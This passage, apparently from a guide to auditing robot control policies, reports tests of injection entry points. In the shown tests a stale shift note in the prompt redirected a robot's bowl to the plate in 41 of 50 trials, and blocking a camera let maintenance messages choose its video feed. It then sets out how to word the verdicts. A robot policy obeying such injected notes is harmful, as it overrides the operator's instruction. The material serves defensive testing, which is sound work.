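| Battery level | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Shift note | 200 of 200 | 163 of 200 | 41 of 50 |

The trace shows that the maintenance topic can affect the policy's input through a branch that never ran during the recordings. If the overhead camera sends nothing for two seconds, a recovery program reads the latest maintenance message to decide which backup camera to use. The auditor cuts off the camera during 20 more replays, and the marker changes the tensors in all of them. Someone who could block the camera and write to the topic could choose which camera's picture the policy receives.

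The operator moves the backup setting to a protected file. The auditor repeats the trace and all 220 replays, and the tensors match every time. The auditor also holds the arm still and sends the marker, in case it switches on a lamp or a screen, but sees no change in the camera images. The 30 closed-loop trials, repeated after the repair, would on their own leave an upper limit of 9.5 per cent. The trace and the matching tensors are stronger evidence.

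The battery level reaches the network, but neither extreme value moves any action past the threshold. In 100 closed-loop trials at the lowest value, the arm puts the bowl on the stove 95 times and fails to finish the other five. With the battery level unchanged, it succeeds 96 times out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. The bowl never ends up on the plate, so the upper limit on the rate of that outcome is 3.0 per cent.

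The shift note turns out to be part of the prompt. An engineer had added it for the planner in an earlier version of the robot, and nobody removed it. The auditor instructs the robot to use the stove in every trial and runs 50 trials with no note, 50 with a note naming the stove and 50 with a note naming the plate. The bowl ends up on the plate in 41 of the 50 trials with the note naming the plate and in none of the other 100. Changing the destination named in the note changes where the robot puts the bowl, so the note is an outside command.

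The operator removes the note from the prompt, and the auditor repeats the trace and the replays. The tensors now match in all 200 calls. The auditor keeps the original result in the report alongside the new one, because other robots may still run the old version.

### Three verdicts

The auditor gives each entry point one of three verdicts: not read, read with no effect detected, or read with an effect. Each verdict applies to a particular version of the robot, so the report should include the hashes that identify it.

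If the policy does not read an entry point, such as the repaired maintenance topic, the auditor can write: "In this version, we found no code that passes maintenance messages to the policy. The policy's inputs were identical with and without a marker in 220 replays, including 20 with a failed camera." The auditor should not claim that the policy resists malicious messages. The verdict also does not cover messages sent straight to the motors, which need the separate check on the output path.

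This verdict depends on the software and wiring around the policy. A new audit is needed after any change to the code, libraries, settings or network, or when a new microphone, camera or operating mode is added. It is also needed if a screen that outsiders can write to is moved into the camera's view. New weights don't require a new audit if they come without new settings or input-processing code, but someone has to check this because developers often publish these files together.

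When the policy reads an input but the tests detect no effect, as with the battery level, the wording has to be narrower: "The policy reads the battery level. Setting it to its lowest or highest value did not measurably change the action in 200 replayed calls. In 100 trials at the lowest value, the bowl never went to the wrong place, so the rate under these conditions is below 3.0 per cent with 95 per cent confidence." Writing "The battery level cannot affect the robot" would claim too much. The report should also describe the scenes and the positive controls.

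This verdict expires sooner because it depends on what the network has learned. It needs a new audit after the changes listed above, after any further training or compression of the weights, and when the robot gets new tasks, objects or surroundings. A matching hash of the weights is not enough to show that the verdict still holds, because other code can change how the policy responds to its inputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that makes a policy attend more to the instruction without altering its weights. When "under" replaced "on" in the Goal suite's instructions, the program cut π0's success at the original task from 76.4 to 36.4 per cent. A field that had no measurable effect before such a change might have one afterwards. A cleverer message might also have an effect where earlier ones had none, so a newly published attack on a similar input is another reason to test again.

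When an input that the policy reads affects its actions, the report should describe the effect and say whether the message's content selected the action. For example: "The instruction named the stove, but the robot moved the bowl to the plate in 41 of 50 trials when a shift note named the plate. It did not do this when the note named the stove." If the content made no difference, the report should call the effect disruption. If the auditor measured only a change in the action chunk, the report should describe that change without claiming where the bowl would go.

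After a repair, the auditor has to repeat the whole test for that entry point, including the controls. Retraining the policy to ignore the note could at best change the verdict to "no effect detected", because the policy would still receive the note. Operators who want to keep an input that can change the robot's actions, such as a voice interface, need a new audit whenever the list of people who can write to it changes. They also need one whenever the robot learns a new task, since an attacker could use the same input to request that task.
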